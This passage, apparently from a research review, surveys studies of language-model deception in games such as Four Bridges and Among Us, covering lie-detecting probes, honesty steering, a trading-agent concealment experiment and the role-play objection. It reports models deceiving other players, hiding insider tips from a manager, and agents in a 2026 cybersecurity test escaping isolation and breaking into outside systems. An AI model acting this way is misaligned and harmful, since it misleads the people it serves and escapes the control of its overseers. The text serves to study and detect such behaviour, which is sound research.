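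A further study could test whether deception in games predicts deception elsewhere by running the eight Four Bridges models on a task such as Smyth and colleagues' file review and checking whether the models that deceived most in the game also made the most false claims about their work. With only eight models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The choice of game version would also matter, because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were equally deceptive in the original game but differed widely in the version where everyone knew that someone was informed.

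### Signs of deception inside a model

Deception in different settings may also share an internal signature. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise dishonesty from them. A linear probe calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If a probe trained on one kind of lie also recognises another kind, the two probably have some internal activity in common.

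In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game of that name to study deception that a model works out for itself over many turns. They rated 18 models on how well they deceive and how well they detect deception. The post announcing the project, also titled *Among Us*, concludes that the most advanced models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* found the opposite pattern in Mafia. A deception rating based on impostors' wins would reflect well-timed kills as well as deception.

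The researchers trained their probes outside the game, on simple factual questions. Before each question, they told the model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. According to their post, these probes detected deception in the game very well. The signal learned from short, instructed lies therefore also appeared when the model deceived at greater length without being explicitly told to.

However, a probe could succeed in such a test by detecting the impostor's role instead of the lie. Impostors have different instructions from crewmates, so their activations may differ even when they tell the truth. To separate the two, *Telling FIBS* (2026) sorts statements from *Among Us* games into four groups of 1,616, covering true and false statements by impostors and by crewmates. A probe that detects lies should separate true from false statements within each role, whereas one that detects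 roles would also flag true statements by impostors.

Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers instructed models to produce all the false crewmate statements. The data also exclude statements that mislead without asserting anything false. A probe could therefore pass this test and still miss equivocation or a misleading choice of true facts, which were common in the games described earlier.

### Making models more honest across settings

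Researchers can also change a model's activations and see whether deception stops. Herbster and colleagues tested this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) by pushing activations in a direction associated with honesty. In a version of *Among Us* played by Llama 3.3 70B, they steered only the two impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to about 95% with one method and 80% with another. Herbster and colleagues found no measurable loss of ability with these methods, so they attribute the change to the impostors' honesty rather than to worse play.

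Casey and colleagues applied the more effective method to Qwen3.6-27B in Four Bridges. For each piece of text, it measures how far the activations *h* point in the honest direction *v*, with *p* = *v* · *h*. If *p* is below a threshold close to zero, the method replaces *h* with

*h* + (μ + ασ − *p*) · *v*.

Here μ is the average value of *p* in honest training examples, σ is its standard deviation, and α sets the strength. In this model μ was 2.62 and σ was 0.55, while dishonest examples averaged −2.76. At α = 0 the method moves dishonest activations to the honest average. At α = 36 it moves them to 22.4, far above the honest average.

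The researchers also tested CATCH, a method by Chang and colleagues that trains the model towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones while deliberately disturbing its inputs. The other three agents were copies of Gemma 4 31B, so these results can't be compared with the earlier ones. Each row of the table comes from 49 runs.

| Condition | Deceptive | Mixed | Another agent entered the death room | Informed agent's mean score |
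| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 86% | 6% | 92% | 1.80 |
| Steering, α = 0 | 67% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 |
| Steering, α = 12 | 35% | 24% | 69% | 1.71 |
| Steering, α = 24 | 4% | 29% | 12% | 1.33 |
| Steering, α = 36 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 1.27 |
| CATCH | 6% | 0% | 22% | 1.37 |

Both methods sharply reduced deception in a game they were not developed for. The 0% deception rate at the strongest steering excludes four mixed runs, in which the model was both honest and deceptive. At intermediate strengths, the model often directed another agent towards the death room and revealed the danger only later.

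The informed agent scored about half a point less when it was honest, roughly what we would expect from the payoffs. Honesty also did not guarantee that the others would listen. The CATCH model named the death room in 94% of runs, but its warnings were short, and 37% of the agents that received one expressed doubt. With the strongest steering, which produced longer warnings, 4% expressed doubt.

Strong steering can also damage a model's reasoning. When the researchers replayed a recorded game at α = 36 without the 300-character limit they had set on the model's private notes, the model got stuck repeating the same four sentences. The limit would have hidden this problem in the reported games.

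These results make it likely that deception in games shares some internal activity with simpler forms of dishonesty. They are weaker evidence about transfer from games to real use, because researchers developed the honesty methods outside games and then applied them to games. A probe or steering direction learned from *Among Us* might depend on the game's roles and fail when a model lies to a customer. The evidence is also not fully independent, since some Four Bridges researchers had helped develop the two methods.

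### Playing a part

A model that lies as a werewolf is doing what the rules of the game require. This does not reveal a wish to deceive, just as playing a murderer does not reveal an actor's wish to kill. Cui and colleagues cite work by Shanahan and colleagues that explains the behaviour of dialogue agents in general as role play. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person reading out a misleading script. The reader may deceive the listener, but the strategy comes from the script.

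Golechha and Garriga-Alonso anticipate part of this objection, arguing in a presentation of their work that many other tests force a situation or persona on a model and make it lie under pressure, while a game lets the model choose how to deceive. Their prompts state the rules and objectives without telling the model to lie. The model can therefore devise its own tactics, but the prompt still assigns it the impostor's goal.

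An experiment by Shkolnikov suggests that models are more inclined to lie when a prompt gives them a deceptive tactic than when it gives them only a motive. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each played an automated trading system that had traded on a secret tip. A manager then asked whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the models preferred the false answer before they chose an answer. This preference was about 48 percentage points higher for Gemma and 24 points higher for Qwen when the prompt supplied the tactic of hiding the tip than when it supplied only a motive for hiding it. A model that invents a lie from the rules of *Among Us* is therefore doing more than following a tactic in its prompt, though it may have learned the tactic from descriptions of such games in its training data.

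He also varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. A model following a fixed script would answer the same way in both cases, so the models were responding to whether the lie could mislead. But when he phrased the question negatively, the differences fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. The result also does not rule out role play, because a good improviser would hide a secret only from characters who don't know it.

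In another test, Shkolnikov told the models that the trading system wanted to maximise its returns. Concealment rose by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when hiding the tip protected the profits, but it also rose by 3 and 4 points when hiding the tip would forfeit them. The models may have been imitating how a greedy trader behaves rather than pursuing the trader's goal, which fits the comparison with an actor. Shkolnikov treats this test as exploratory because the models did not represent the payoffs reliably.

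Four Bridges answers the objection better, because it gives no agent the role of a liar and an honest agent can still get the highest score. The prompt does give agents the goal of maximising points, though, and Casey and colleagues accept that deception is a rational way to pursue it, but they reply that this makes it no less deceptive.

The comparison with an actor also fails when the listener does not know that there is a performance. A theatre audience knows that the murderer is an actor, and Werewolf players expect some of the others to lie. A company can tell a model to play a salesperson and maximise revenue, but its customers have not agreed to be lied to. If the model hides a product defect, they are misled even though it was playing a role.

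Shkolnikov also applies the objection to the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into outside systems. The task and the surrounding software supplied the objective and kept the agents working on it. He therefore considers the incident strong evidence that the models were capable and posed a control risk, but not that they had malicious or deceptive aims of their own. The role-play objection is a good reason not to infer a hidden wish to deceive from a game of Werewolf, but it is much less reassuring about models deployed with goals that deception would help them achieve.

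### How closely games resemble other settings

Starace and colleagues raise a different objection, that some methods of deception work only in games. They judge a method's ecological validity by asking whether it could function where real harm would occur. One of their examples is an agent by Aitchison and colleagues that plays hidden-role games. It uses Bayes' rule to predict how each action would change its opponents' beliefs about its role, then chooses an action that helps its side without revealing that role. Starace and colleagues consider its ecological validity "near-zero" because the agent needs a fixed list of actions that everyone can see, a stable group of players with definite roles, and opponents who reason about those roles.

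They say that Solly, the Liar's Poker program, has negligible ecological validity for similar reasons. Solly chooses from a finite set of legal bids, knows how many digits each player holds, and plays a game in which a challenge settles every claim. A person who lies in a business deal faces no such limits and may never have to reveal the truth.

They judge systems that use ordinary language differently. They think that LSPO's process for training Werewolf agents to favour certain kinds of speech could transfer to other conversations, even if the trained agents could not. They give Cicero "moderate ecological validity at the process level", because a program in any text negotiation could use a similar filter to reject messages that reveal a hostile plan. They rate a system by Dogra and colleagues highest. It needs no adaptation because it already writes amendments to real bills in the US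 Congress, hiding which company would benefit.

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Starace and colleagues noticed only after scoring their examples that they had both been considering how well each method would transfer. The ratings also apply to particular methods, a narrower question than whether a model's behaviour in games predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Solly can only play Liar's Poker, but a language model that plays Werewolf can also talk to customers without any change to its weights, so Solly's low rating does not automatically apply to general language models.

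However, Starace and colleagues may underestimate how much LSPO depends on its game. LSPO learns by playing many games with a clear winner, but a real conversation can't be replayed thousands of times to see which lie works best. Training a deceptive AI salesperson this way would require simulated customers who react like real ones. Results from He and colleagues show how hard that could be, since their model learned to hide from Gemma but got no better at hiding from Qwen3.8-27B.
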